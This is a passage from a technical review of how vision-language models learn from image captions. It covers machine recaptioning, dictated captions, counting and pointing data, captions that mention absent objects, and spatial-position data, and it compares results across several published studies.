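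Studies of altered pictures have mostly recorded whether answers are right, not how confident the models are, but their accuracy figures allow a rough calculation. If a model with the average scores from *CounterCount* had confidence that matched its 91.6% accuracy on ordinary pictures and did not change on altered ones, it would be overconfident by about 42 points on the altered pictures. If the test mixed both kinds equally and the model were 70.6% confident throughout, its calibration error would be zero, even though it would be 21 points underconfident on ordinary pictures and 21 points overconfident on altered ones.

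Accuracy alone cannot show whether real models lower their confidence on odd pictures. Vo and colleagues call the models they tested overconfident, but they infer this from behaviour, such as o3 answering without reasoning and o4-mini not using its tools. A model may skip those steps for other reasons, such as a tendency to answer short questions quickly.

### Frequencies in the world and in photographs

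Calibration also depends on what the model's probabilities are about. A model that has learned captions perfectly is well calibrated about what captioners write, but not about the colours of bananas. Likewise, a generator can match how often things appear in photographs without matching how often they occur in the world. A working clock is within the range that Cazzaniga counts as 10:10 for eight minutes in every twelve hours, or about 1% of the time. When no time is specified, generators put 72% of their clocks in that range. That is far too high for clocks in general, but it may be about right for clocks in watch advertisements.

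Direct tests of whether models capture how often things occur are mostly about colour, and Paik and colleagues test only how models rank the colours. A model could put yellow's share for lemons at 99% or at the 73% implied by people's ratings, and yellow would rank first either way.

### Where the expectations come from

Text-only models' mistakes about typical colours show that models overrate notable features because of what people write. Their tendency to overrate typical features is harder to explain, because none of the studies of altered pictures varied the training captions.

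The language model is one likely source of these typical answers. Its training text includes reference works and children's books, which state that chickens have two legs and that the American flag has thirteen stripes, even though captions don't. When Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name on the altered picture, such as "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points.

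Alzahrani and colleagues conclude instead that the expectation comes from the visual side. When they replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", the results hardly changed. This shows that the model doesn't need the name to form the expectation. But the model can recognize a parrot from the picture, and what it then recalls about parrots could still come from text.

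The pictures themselves are a second source of these defaults, and the most likely one for the clocks. Photographers' choices matter more here than caption writers' choices, although Cazzaniga did not test where the default comes from. Captions may strengthen it by leaving out the time on the few clocks that show a different one. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that when captions omit details, models are pushed towards the most frequent combinations. As an illustration, which they did not measure, they suggest that a search for "a flag" might return mostly American flags.

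Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids for their test, so they were unfamiliar to the models, yet 43.45% of the answers matched the surrounding cells instead of the cell in question. Models' tendency to give the expected answer therefore comes partly from the image itself rather than from knowledge of the world, and better captions might not remove that part.

### Asking what colour it is

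A direct question avoids the part of the problem that comes from mention rates. When a model captions a banana, it has to predict both the colour and whether a captioner would mention it. Any proper answer to "what colour is it?" names a colour, so the obviousness of yellow no longer makes the word less likely. If a photograph is equally likely to show a yellow or a green banana, the two answers become equally likely.

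This works only if the model's training questions did not depend on captions. If a language model wrote those questions from captions, and asked about colour only where the caption named one, the answer to most questions about a banana's colour would be "green".

A direct question helps much less with the second error, as the five-legged puma shows. Ambiguity could be part of the reason, since "How many legs does this animal have?" may sound like a question about pumas in general. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) separates the two meanings by showing a blue strawberry and asking either "What color is this strawberry here?" or what colour a strawberry usually is. It analyses only the pictures for which the model answered both questions as expected, so it shows that models can tell the questions apart but not how often they do.

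Ambiguity can't explain most of the errors, though. Alzahrani and colleagues told models that some pictures were altered and to count only what they saw. The models' accuracy on altered pictures rose 4.3 points, to 53.8%, while people scored about 97.5% with or without the instruction.

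## What does recaptioning by machine add, and what does it lose?

Developers often deal with uninformative captions by recaptioning, which means having a model look at each training image and write new text for it. The prompt can be simple. In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024), a version of LLaVA captioned about 1.3 billion web images when prompted for a detailed caption, as descriptive as possible.

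Developers then have to decide what to do with the original text. In *VeCLIP*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a photograph of a house whose alt text is "112 Lafayette Dr." A language model that rewrites this text without seeing the picture can only produce something like "112 Lafayette Drive". Lai and colleagues instead had LLaVA describe each picture in fewer than 20 words without seeing the alt text, then had a second model merge the two. The merged caption for the house mentions a white roof, a front porch, a garden and the address.

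*HQ-CLIP* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this in one step, by giving a single model both the image and the alt text and telling it to use the text as a reference but follow the image where the two conflicted. Captioning 150 million images with GPT-4o would have been too expensive, so GPT-4o wrote 10,000 sample captions, and a smaller open model, Qwen2-VL, was trained on these to write the rest. Including the alt text helped a little. In a trial on 14.7 million images, CLIP models averaged 39.9% over 38 tests when the captioner was given the alt text and 38.7% when it was not.

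### Captioners learn to omit things too

Captioning models learn from captions, so they can learn to leave out the same things that people do. Betker, Goh and colleagues found this while building OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, they list what human captions commonly omit, including the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of objects, their ordinary colours and sizes, and any writing in the picture. Their first captioner, trained on web data, described pictures well but showed "a reluctance to describe details". They corrected this by training it further on long captions that covered the background, colours, style and visible text as well as the main subject.

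A captioner that imitates COCO's human-written captions more closely is not necessarily a better source of training text. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, 2023) compared the captions of a model called BLIP2 before and after further training on COCO. The training raised BLIP2's score on CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely captions resemble human ones, from 80.6 to 119.7. But a CLIP model trained on the new captions was less accurate on ImageNet (22.7% instead of 28.1%), though better at matching Flickr photographs with their captions (54.9% instead of 50.7%). The new captions were also less varied, with 1.97 million different three-word sequences in a million captions, down from 2.72 million.

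### How much of the original text to keep

Wei and colleagues trained on the same 14.7 million images each time, varying the share of machine-written text. The table shows the results as percentages. "Retrieval" is the average score on three tests of matching images with texts.

| Share of machine-written text | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 28.6 | 36.8 |
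| A quarter | 40.0 | 34.3 | 38.8 |
| Half | 40.9 | 35.7 | 39.8 |
| Three-quarters | 40.2 | 37.3 | 39.9 |
| All | 35.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 |

Every mixture beat either kind of text alone. Wei and colleagues chose 75%, but the overall average is almost the same at 50%, and ImageNet accuracy is slightly higher there. With no original text, ImageNet accuracy was lower than with original text alone.

The loss of information from the alt text explains at most part of why machine captions do badly on their own. Lai and colleagues produced captions that contain information from the alt text, and a CLIP model trained only on them still did much worse on ImageNet. The table gives their results for 12 million images.

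| Training text | ImageNet | Finding the right caption for a COCO photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Alt text | 31.1 | 22.6 |
| Merged captions | 21.0 | 46.8 |
| One or the other, at random | 37.5 | 46.0 |

Lai and colleagues suggest two reasons. The ImageNet test compares each picture with short phrases such as "a photo of a dog", which look little like the longer merged captions. The language model also wrote all the merged captions in much the same style. Alternating between alt text and merged captions kept nearly all of the gain in retrieval and gave a better ImageNet score than alt text alone.

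Other researchers chose different proportions. Nguyen and colleagues kept the original text for the 30% of images that it matched best, as judged by CLIP. They used BLIP2's captions for the rest, discarding any that also matched poorly. This gave the best ImageNet accuracy in their 128-million-image trial, but BLIP2's captions alone did better at retrieval. Betker and colleagues used 95% machine captions because an image generator benefits from detailed descriptions. The best share of machine captions depends on what the model is for and how its developers test it.

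Mixing seems to help generative models less. *CapsFusion* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained such models on 100 million images. Their captions for COCO images scored 85.5 on CIDEr after training on alt text, 96.9 after training on machine captions and 95.0 after training on an equal mixture. Merging each image's two texts into one caption raised the score to 115.7. Mixing probably helps less because a contrastive model only has to recognise which text belongs to a picture, whereas a generative model has to write the text. If half of its examples are advertisements and half are plain descriptions, it has to guess which kind to produce.

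Merging takes a lot of computation because a language model has to process every caption. Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT merge a million pairs of captions and trained an open model, LLaMA-2, to imitate it. Human judges compared 100 examples and found LLaMA-2's captions at least as good as ChatGPT's in 80. Captioning 120 million images this way still took 128 graphics processors about 12 days.

### Better retrieval, smaller gains in classification

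Recaptioning can make up for having far fewer pictures, at least in retrieval. Wei and colleagues trained HQ-CLIP on about 147 million recaptioned images and compared it with a model of the same design trained on 2 billion images. HQ-CLIP scored 52.5% on COCO, against 51.9% for the other model, and 77.9% against 77.3% on Flickr30K, another set of photographs with commissioned captions. The margins are tiny, and the paper's tables give HQ-CLIP 52.2% on COCO rather than 52.5%. But a model trained on the smaller set with its original text scored only 43.7% on COCO and 68.2% on Flickr30K.

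New captions don't account for all of this improvement. With the captions alone, the model reached 50.4% on COCO and 75.8% on Flickr30K, which is below the 2-billion-image model. HQ-CLIP passed that model only after Wei and colleagues also trained it to reject plausible but false descriptions of an image and to predict short tags for what the image showed. The captioning model wrote both the false descriptions and the tags.

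The added tasks mattered even more for classification. On ImageNet, the new captions alone lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 67.7%, and the added tasks raised it to 70.6%. Short tags resemble ImageNet's class names, which can get lost among the other details in long descriptions.

The gains in classification also shrink as datasets grow. Lai and colleagues measured an ImageNet gain of 6.5 points with 12 million images and 0.9 with 200 million. On COCO, the gain in finding the right caption for a picture was 23 points with 12 million images and still 13.6 with 300 million. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the ImageNet gain fell, from 2.5 points with 400 million images to 1.2 with 1.28 billion.

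Retrieval tests favour machine captions for their style, which has little to do with how much of the image they describe. The texts in COCO and Flickr30K are sentences that people wrote to describe a picture. Captioning models write in much the same way as paid captioners, while alt text is often something else, such as a slogan or an address. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning the kind of text that the tests use. BLIP2 had also been trained on COCO, so Nguyen and colleagues left COCO out of their comparison of larger datasets.

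More detail in a caption doesn't always help. The captions that Wei and colleagues generated were on average four times as long as the original text, and CLIP's text encoder reads at most 77 tokens. Training on one sentence chosen at random from the long caption gave much better retrieval on Flickr30K than training on the full text or on a short caption written for the purpose. Of the methods compared, the one with the lowest training loss performed worst. Single sentences probably work better because contrastive training lets a model ignore any detail it doesn't need to match an image with its caption, and a single sentence contains fewer such details.

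Accurate captions also make it possible to write useful false ones. Swapping two words in "112 Lafayette Dr." doesn't produce a wrong description of the house, because the caption never described it. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) trains only CLIP's text encoder, using about a million images with detailed captions. In one version, the images come from LAION and are recaptioned. The method joins pairs of images side by side and swaps words between their captions to create false ones. On a test where the model has to prefer two differently worded true captions to a false one with swapped words, the score rose from 45.7% to 61.1%. Because the method also relies on the false captions and joined images, the gain can't be attributed to better descriptions alone.

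### Names and facts about the world

Yu and colleagues discuss an image with the original caption "A male Northern Cardinal is feeding a fledgling", followed by the birds' position on a tree branch. The machine caption is "Two birds sitting on a tree branch". It is accurate and even gives the number of birds, but it leaves out the species, the adult's sex, the young bird's age and what the adult is doing, all of which a person included because they were worth knowing.

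Yu and colleagues trace the loss to training captioners on datasets such as COCO and Conceptual Captions, which leave out people's names. A captioner trained on such data uses general terms, and so does a model trained on its captions. In the paper's examples, models trained on alt text could identify celebrities, artworks and the location of an event, but the model trained on machine captions could not.

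They also gave the models SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test of different visual skills. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training text | All questions | Reading text in the picture | Visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text | 48.7 | 34.1 | 48.6 |
| Machine captions | 43.2 | 12.9 | 35.0 |
| Merged captions | 49.8 | 20.0 | 47.1 |

Merging machine captions with alt text made up the loss on most skills but not on reading text. Adding more machine captions also stopped helping after a certain point. The COCO score fell from 102.5 after 10 million images to 96.9 after 100 million, while with alt text it rose from 75.1 to 85.5. The machine captions came from BLIP, an older model that wrote about nine words per picture, so the results may exaggerate what a modern captioner would lose.

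A better test of names is whether a model can recognise a person. Lai and colleagues gave their models photographs of faces and measured how well they found other pictures of the same person. At 200 million images, the model trained on alt text scored 56.5, and the one trained on half alt text and half merged captions scored 48.5, so even partial recaptioning made the model noticeably worse at telling faces apart. At 12 million images recaptioning caused no such loss, perhaps because a small dataset seldom contains many pictures of the same person. Scores for landmarks fell only slightly, from 87.0 to 86.4.

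Names of actions can disappear in the same way. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Meta on billions of images and videos from Facebook and Instagram. Captions that an internal model wrote for the videos improved the matching of videos with texts by 6% over the users' own captions. But accuracy on Kinetics, a benchmark for recognizing human actions in videos, fell by 4% when training used only machine captions.

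Researchers at Meta first suspected that the drop in accuracy on Kinetics came from repeated phrases in some of the captions. Having a language model rewrite the captions improved retrieval by a further 4%, but the researchers attribute the drop to the missing hashtags. A user who tags a video with the name of a dance or sport states its subject, which a machine caption may describe without naming. The researchers therefore trained the model on both texts, with one loss for the machine caption and one for the hashtags. Giving the two losses equal weight recovered the lost accuracy and kept the gains in retrieval.

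Developers who know the right name can give it to the captioner. *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (Enomoto and Yamaguchi, 2026) did this for labelled collections of birds, cars, flowers and other things. The prompt contained the name and a question about how the picture differed from similar ones, and every final caption began with the name. CLIP models trained further on these captions averaged 82.1% over 12 collections, against 77.4% for ordinary training on the labels. However, another method that used only a fixed phrase containing the name reached 81.5%. With a different image encoder, the two methods scored 86.8% and 86.7% respectively. Most of the improvement came from the name, and the detailed description added little.

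### Less variety and a house style

Machine captions can be more descriptive than alt text individually but less varied as a set. Nguyen and colleagues found that a typical BLIP2 caption contained more words, and a larger share of words for visible things, than the original text. Across a whole dataset, however, the BLIP2 captions used fewer different three-word sequences, and this gap widened as the dataset grew. Yu and colleagues counted about 10 million different three-word sequences in 10 million BLIP captions, and 71 million in their merged captions for the same images.

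This count is a crude measure. Misspellings and serial numbers inflate it, and two captions can have the same content in different words. But a model learns a word's meaning from the range of pictures and sentences it appears in, so uniform captions can limit what the model learns even when each one is accurate.

Betker and colleagues also point to smaller patterns: a captioner might end every caption with a full stop, write them all at about the same length, or always begin with "a". An image generator trained on such captions may then work badly with prompts that look different. DALL-E 3's training data included 5% original captions to keep the text closer to how people write.

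Other developers try to make the captioner less uniform. *Role-SynthCLIP* (Huangfu, Wang and Wang, 2025) used a captioning model to describe each picture in five different roles, such as an observer of details, an analyst of composition and someone responding to the mood. The average retrieval score on six tests was 7.5 points higher than for a comparable model trained on the same million images. Average accuracy on five classification tests was 69.6%, slightly below the original CLIP's 70.3%. Varying the point of view therefore improved retrieval but did not restore the benefits of original text for classification.

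Even with different roles, one model writes all the captions, and this may matter more than the wording. People who caption pictures on the web have different interests, so one may include a detail that another leaves out. If a captioning model always leaves out a certain kind of detail, there is no other captioner to include it.

### Details that aren't there

A captioner trained to give detailed descriptions may name a flower's species even when it can't identify it, whereas a person can just write "a flower". Betker and colleagues found that their captioner often invented the genus and species of plants in botanical drawings, even when the correct name was written on the drawing. With birds, it either invented the species or left it out. As a result, DALL-E 3 was unreliable when a prompt asked for a particular species.

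Language models that rewrite captions without seeing the picture invent more details. Yu and colleagues describe a photograph of a sign asking guests to leave advice and good wishes, originally captioned "Wedding Day Blackboard". A method that rewrote the caption from this text alone described a romantic photo of two people on their wedding day with a chalkboard behind them, though neither the picture nor the original caption includes two people. When Yu and colleagues trained a generative model on such rewrites, it scored lower on COCO than one trained on the unedited alt text.

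Checking for invented details is harder than counting words. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate from 0 to 10 how well 10,000 captions fitted their images. The average rose from 7.8 for the original text to 8.4 for the new captions. Deliberately false descriptions scored 0.5, so GPT-4o could tell a wrong caption from a right one. But the average doesn't show how many captions contain a false detail, because a mostly correct caption can still include an invented species.

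Average CLIP similarity between image and text is an even weaker check. Nguyen and colleagues report 0.251 for BLIP2's captions and 0.208 for the original text, which shows that the machine captions are more relevant. But CLIP scores depend little on position and often fail to reflect the word "not", so a caption that puts a cat on the wrong side of a dog will score about as well as a correct one.

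Some developers filter captions with a model trained for the purpose. Huangfu and colleagues had GPT-5 score sample captions and explain its scores, taught a small model to do the same, and removed the captions with the lowest scores. Mishra and colleagues estimate that less than 1% of the video captions had invented content, repeated phrases or excessive length, but elsewhere in the paper they put repetition alone at about 3%. They don't say how they found the invented content.

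Models tend to report what is typical, so they are particularly likely to get unusual details wrong. Asked for a detailed caption of a three-legged dog, a captioner may write that it is standing on all four legs, whereas a person would probably mention the missing one. Human and machine captions may therefore fail on different pictures, since people may leave out ordinary details. None of the recaptioning studies tested this, but it is a reason to show the captioner the original text and tell it what to do when text and image disagree. Wei and colleagues told theirs to trust the image, which removes errors in the alt text but could also discard a correct detail that the captioner failed to see.

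### Training on machine captions alone

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenVision 2*, dropped the original text and trained image encoders only on machine captions of public web images. They also dropped contrastive training, so the encoder learned only by helping a text decoder predict the caption. An earlier version had used both kinds of text and both kinds of training. For one common size of encoder, the simpler method cut training time from 83 hours to 57.

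The captions were better than those Yu and colleagues had tested. They came from a new version of the 1.3-billion-image dataset, in which the captioner was given the alt text. It also chose its words with some randomness, whereas the first version's captioner had always taken the most probable one. Names and unusual wording could therefore still enter the captions, even though the model never had to predict the alt text.

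Liu and colleagues tested each encoder by building it into a LLaVA model and asking the model questions about pictures. The table compares encoders of the same size and resolution, some trained by OpenAI on web text and others trained with the first or second OpenVision method. The first two rows come from a LLaVA-1.5 set-up, and the last comes from a newer set-up with higher resolution.

| Test | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenVision | OpenVision 2 |
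|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about text in pictures | 56.1 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| SEED-Bench | 66.0 | 69.5 | 69.3 |
| Questions about charts | 70.0 | 68.0 | 62.3 |

OpenVision 2 mostly matched its predecessor, though it did worse on charts in the newer set-up. So a good encoder doesn't need to train on original captions, at least for use inside a generative model. But these tests barely cover identifying people or naming rare objects, where the other studies found the clearest losses. The two models also differ in both training loss and text, so comparing them can't show how an encoder would do if it also learned to predict the original text.

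### Captions for image generators

Omitted details affect an image generator differently, because it has to produce the picture from the text. If a photograph of a kitchen includes a sink that the caption doesn't mention, the generator learns to draw sinks that the prompt doesn't mention. It also gets no practice at connecting the word "sink" with what it draws.

To test whether better captions help, Betker and colleagues trained generators of the same design on the same images with different captions. They had each generator produce 50,000 images and used CLIP to score how well the images matched the text. Generators trained on 95% machine captions scored slightly better than one trained on original captions when the prompts came from people, and much better when CLIP compared the images with long descriptions. They also compared generators trained on 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% machine captions.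 The 95% version did best, and they stopped the 65% version early because it was so far behind.

CLIP's scores can't show whether the generators followed instructions about number or position, since CLIP itself is poor at judging position. Other results for DALL-E 3 are more impressive but harder to attribute to captions. GPT-4 with vision judged 70.4% of DALL-E 3's pictures correct on a set of test prompts, compared with 49.0% for DALL-E 2. But DALL-E 3 was also larger and had other improvements that Betker and colleagues didn't test separately. They found that GPT-4 was no better than chance at judging the number of objects, so they also had people rate the images, and the raters preferred DALL-E 3 too.

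A generator trained on long descriptions works best with long prompts, which few people write. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4 expand the prompt first. GPT-4 turned "A bird scaring a scarecrow" into a description of a large bird swooping over a sunlit field towards a scarecrow with tattered clothes and a straw hat. When GPT-4 expanded the test prompts, the share of pictures judged correct rose to 81.0% for DALL-E 3 but only to 52.4% for DALL-E 2. Users still leave out whatever seems obvious to them, and a language model now fills in those details.

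Betker and colleagues also found that DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and "underneath". They blame the captioner, which was unreliable at stating where things were. The captioner wrote 95% of the training captions, so DALL-E 3 had few other examples to learn these phrases from.

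## Can the missing information be asked for directly?

Developers can tell a captioning model or a person what to mention. LLaVA-1.5's developers asked GPT-4 for object counts and relative positions, and Molmo's developers asked human annotators for the same. Kamath and colleagues measured how often both models' training text included this information, using the word searches and hand checks they had applied to LAION. Both models also trained on existing collections of questions and captions, so only part of the text comes from GPT-4 or Molmo's annotators. The table gives percentages of all texts.

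| Information in the text | LLaVA-1.5, word found | LLaVA-1.5, estimated true rate | Molmo, word found | Molmo, estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 5.8 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Number | 12.4 | 6.0 | 28.8 | 16.8 |
| Absence | 5.2 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Time | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 0.3 |

Counts and positions are far more common here than in LAION. Absence and time, which neither team asked for, remain rare. Kamath and colleagues conclude that language models, which learn from text people wrote, leave out the same things people do unless prompted to include them.

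GPT-4 also got details wrong. Only about half of the number words in LLaVA-1.5's training text give a true count of something in the picture, and only about a quarter of the words for absence express a real absence. In COCO, where people wrote the captions, 96% of the number words give a true count. Some of the failures are words used in another sense, but Kamath and colleagues also found many false statements, such as "left of" where the picture shows the opposite. They don't report how many. They also write that LLaVA-1.5's true rates are no higher than COCO's. Their figures support this for number (6.0% against 10.4%) but not for position (4.7% against 3.7%).

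### Errors that pass from one model to the next

A captioner that is bad at describing where objects are writes wrong positions into the next model's training data. That model then learns position badly, and developers may use it to write more captions. Kamath and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. DALL-E 3's trouble with "to the left of" is probably an example.

How much harm this does depends on the kind of error. Suppose a captioner confuses left and right at random in 30% of its captions. A model that learns these captions perfectly will give "left" a probability of 70% when the cat is on the left, so its more probable answer is still correct. Random errors mostly mean that the model needs more examples, unless the captioner is wrong half the time, in which case its captions contain no information about left and right. Errors that follow a pattern are worse. If the captioner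 gives every dog four legs, more captions will only make the next model more likely to give a three-legged dog four legs. Models that report what is typical make errors of this kind, but Kamath and colleagues did not train successive models to measure how fast the errors grow.

Avoiding the problem requires taking the missing fact from a source other than the captioner's own guess, such as a person who looks at the picture, an existing label, or the data a program used to draw the picture.

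### Describing pictures aloud

People who have to type long descriptions tend to name a few prominent things and stop, or they may paste in text from a chatbot. Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Molmo and PixMo*, avoided both problems by having annotators speak. For each of 712,000 web images, a person talked for at least 60 seconds, or 90 in later stages, while answering seven set questions, which covered the number and positions of objects. The recording was also proof that no model had written the description. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model that could not see the image turned the transcript into a tidy caption. The captions average 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO.

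The language model could have introduced errors while tidying, and nobody checked each caption against its picture, but the model did have a person's account to work from. A Molmo model trained on all the captions averaged 76.9% over 11 tests, compared with 74.9% for one trained on none.

Machine captions did just as well by that measure. When Deitke and colleagues had GPT-4o caption the same images, the resulting model averaged 77.5%, and people preferred its answers 55% of the time, excluding ties. So dictation wasn't necessary for good general results, at least for anyone willing to depend on a company's stronger model. But most of the 11 tests are about documents, charts and general knowledge. Two test counting and none is devoted to time or negation, so the comparison barely tests the information people usually leave out.

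### More numbers, and pointing

Kamath and colleagues tested the effect of more counting data by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 separately on two sets of about 26,000 examples each. One set contained only LLaVA's usual instruction data, 6.9% of which involves counting. In the other, 9,000 examples came from TallyQA, an existing collection of counting questions, which raised the share to 39%. They chose 39% to match the share of captions in their annotator study that gave a number when the instructions asked for one.

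The model scored 49.8% on their counting test before this training, 50.7% after the ordinary data and 54.4% after the counting data. (Elsewhere they give the starting score as 48.9%. Of the two figures, only 48.9% is possible on a 507-question test.) The counting data's advantage over the ordinary data is 3.7 points, or 19 questions, so chance could account for much of it.

The experiment also used better data than the instructions produced. It had 1,000 TallyQA examples for each number from two to ten, whereas the people in the annotator study had mostly written "two". Kamath and colleagues tested only counting after this training, so they can't say whether other skills improved or got worse. They regard the experiment as a small substitute for collecting a full pretraining set, which they couldn't afford.

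PixMo also provides data for teaching models to count without number words in captions. Deitke and colleagues asked annotators to point at something in an image, describe it, and then point to every other instance of it. The 2.3 million annotations they collected include cases where the thing named was not in the picture, so the data records absence without negated sentences. Pointing is also much faster than drawing a box around each object.

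A model trained on these examples writes the coordinates of each object in turn and then gives the total. On the harder of two counting tests, a model trained to point before counting scored 86.3%, against 80.2% for one trained to give only the number. On the easier test the gap was 1.5 percentage points. Pointing after giving the number and pointing at random locations both gave worse results than not pointing at all, so the gain does not come merely from writing a longer answer.

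The harder test favours this method, because the same team built it from the same kind of images as some of the training data. Pointing also did little for other skills. Without the pointing data, the average over the 11 tests, including the two on counting, fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. Models took longer to learn pointing than question answering, so the researchers had to give the pointing data a larger share of training.

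### Captions that mention what is absent

Alhamoud and colleagues added statements about absent objects to existing captions on a much larger scale. They started with CC12M, about 10 million web images with their text. A language model, LLaMA 3.1, listed the objects each caption mentioned and suggested others that might plausibly have been in the picture. An object detector then checked that the mentioned objects were present and the suggested ones were not. Without this check, the language model would often have written "no fork" about a picture with a fork that the captioner hadn't mentioned.

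LLaMA 3.1 then wrote three new captions per image that mentioned missing objects, about 30 million in total. It wrote about 40 million more for multiple-choice training, with one correct caption and three wrong ones for each image. The table shows results on COCO for CLIP and for NegCLIP, a version other researchers had trained to pay more attention to word order. The search columns give the percentage of searches that returned the right picture among the first five.

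| Further training on | CLIP, ordinary search | CLIP, search with negation | CLIP, multiple choice | NegCLIP, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 | 28.6 |
| Original CC12M text | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 | 28.9 |
| Negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 | 40.4 |
| Negated captions and multiple choice | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 | 56.2 |

The abstract reports a 28% gain on multiple-choice questions, but the introduction reports 40%. The 28% is NegCLIP's rise of 27.6 percentage points. The 40% is probably a relative increase, because no model gained 40 points and CLIP's accuracy rose by 39% of its starting value on COCO and by 40% on a set of videos.

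Both places also report a 10% gain on searches with negation, which matches CLIP's rise from 48.0% to 57.8%. But ordinary CC12M text alone raised the score to 54.5%, so the negated captions account for only about three of those ten points. Their effect on multiple choice is much clearer, because the ordinary text made CLIP worse at it.

The training that gave CLIP its best multiple-choice score worsened its search results. Its ordinary search score fell to 54.2%, below its score with the original text. On videos, both kinds of search were worse than before any further training. NegCLIP lost little or nothing. Giving more weight to the multiple-choice loss improves fine distinctions but harms search, so Alhamoud and colleagues had to look for a balance.

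Even the best score, 56.2%, is far from reliable when guessing gives 25%. It may also slightly overstate the models' ability, because LLaMA 3.1 worded the training captions as well as the paraphrased test questions, which have the same four-way format. The detector can check only for objects, so the new captions don't cover absent actions or properties.

A smaller set of captions by Kang and colleagues includes properties. Given a photograph with a marked region, GPT-4o listed properties that were present and others that one might expect but were missing, then wrote a true and a false caption, such as "A woman without a red hoodie". GPT-4o then checked its own captions, and a model that answers questions about images matched each one to the right person or object. The share of negating words in the 91,110 captions is about 200 times that in the photographs' original captions.

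Training on these captions and merging "not" with the word it modifies improved the object detector Grounding DINO by 7.2 points of average precision on descriptions of what is absent and 6.3 on descriptions of what is present. A similar treatment of Qwen2.5-VL helped more with presence (4.3 points) than with absence (1.4). Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from matching descriptions to objects better in general. Kang and colleagues changed the data and the model together, so these figures can't separate the effects of the two changes.

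### Questions about position

Position is harder to check than absence, because a detector can find objects but cannot determine whose left is meant. *SpaRE* (Ogezi and Shi, 2025) used a small language model to turn statements about position from three collections of long human descriptions, including PixMo's, into questions and answers. As with LLaVA's instruction data, the language model had no access to the images, but the descriptions it received were much longer.

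They kept only descriptions that mentioned spatial relations, because the model tended to invent relations without this filter. This left 455,000 of about 1.6 million descriptions, which yielded 3.4 million question-answer pairs. Automatic checks removed duplicates, answers that did not appear in the description, and questions that CLIP judged unrelated to the picture. CLIP can barely tell left from right, so its check could not catch a wrong position. People therefore looked at a sample of 400 pairs and found errors in about 4%. If that rate holds throughout, the set contains roughly 135,000 wrong pairs.

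Ogezi and Shi trained two sizes of Qwen2-VL further on these questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after.

| Test | 2 billion, before | 2 billion, after | 7 billion, before | 7 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two household objects (on, under, left, right) | 44.6 | 93.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| True or false statements about position | 70.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 85.4 |
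| Relations in three dimensions | 46.5 | 54.4 | 49.2 | 57.5 |
| Questions about everyday photographs | 58.6 | 63.5 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| HallusionBench (false perceptions) | 61.2 | 58.2 | 59.9 | 56.3 |

The 49% improvement that Ogezi and Shi report comes from the household test, which OpenCLIP failed. Their text gives the small model's average gain on position tests as about 9%, but their table shows a rise from 59.8% to 77.6%, or nearly 18 points. The larger model gained about 3 points. It had already mastered the simplest tests, so the new questions could improve its scores only on the harder ones. On relations in three dimensions, both models gained about eight points.

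Other skills changed little. The small model improved at reading text in pictures and at questions requiring specialist knowledge, while the larger one did slightly worse on most general tests. Both fell by three to four points on HallusionBench. Ogezi and Shi conclude that general performance did not suffer, but they do not address this drop.

People describing a picture usually give positions from the viewer's perspective, so the questions in the new data do too. The trained models still struggled to take the viewpoint of someone in the scene. Ogezi and Shi suggest that correcting this would require annotators to record whose viewpoint each relation uses.

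### Changing the picture to fit the words

A caption that mentions the colour of a boat helps most if the model also sees a boat of another colour. Wu and colleagues therefore developed BiAug, which generates new images as well as new captions. They started with up to 300,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. ChatGPT guessed from each caption which objects might be visible, and a detector kept those it found in the image, so the method could include objects the caption had left out. ChatGPT then wrote two contrasting descriptions of an object's colour, shape, material or some other property, such as "a blue boat" and "a red boat". An image generator redrew the object to match each description.

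CLIP models trained further on these examples were better at matching properties to objects than models trained for as long on the original pairs. The advantage grew with the amount of data. Gains on ordinary retrieval were small. The right COCO picture came first for 35.6% of captions, compared with 34.6% after training on the original pairs and 33.1% before further training.

The checks mattered more than the amount of data. Wu and colleagues discarded examples where the detector was less than 90% confident, which removed over a third of them. Without this filter, the method did worse than ordinary training on every test of word order and properties. They describe no check that the redrawn boat is blue. They acknowledge that running a language model and an image generator for every example takes a lot of computation.

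Redrawing images cannot teach a model what is typical. It has the same effect as making captioners always mention the chosen property, but it also changes how often that property occurs. A model can learn to recognise red and blue from redrawn boats, but the proportions of each colour come from ChatGPT rather than from real boats.

Such pipelines are often criticized for their cost. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?*, add that outside models may already contain information about the tests researchers use later, so leaked knowledge could account for part of an apparent gain. They instead make difficult mismatches by mixing and slightly altering the vectors of captions and images already in the batch. This adds less than 10% to training time and raised a CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 10.4% to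 11.0%. But because it introduces no new facts about the pictures, it can only sharpen distinctions that the captions already support.

### Answers that do not come from a captioner

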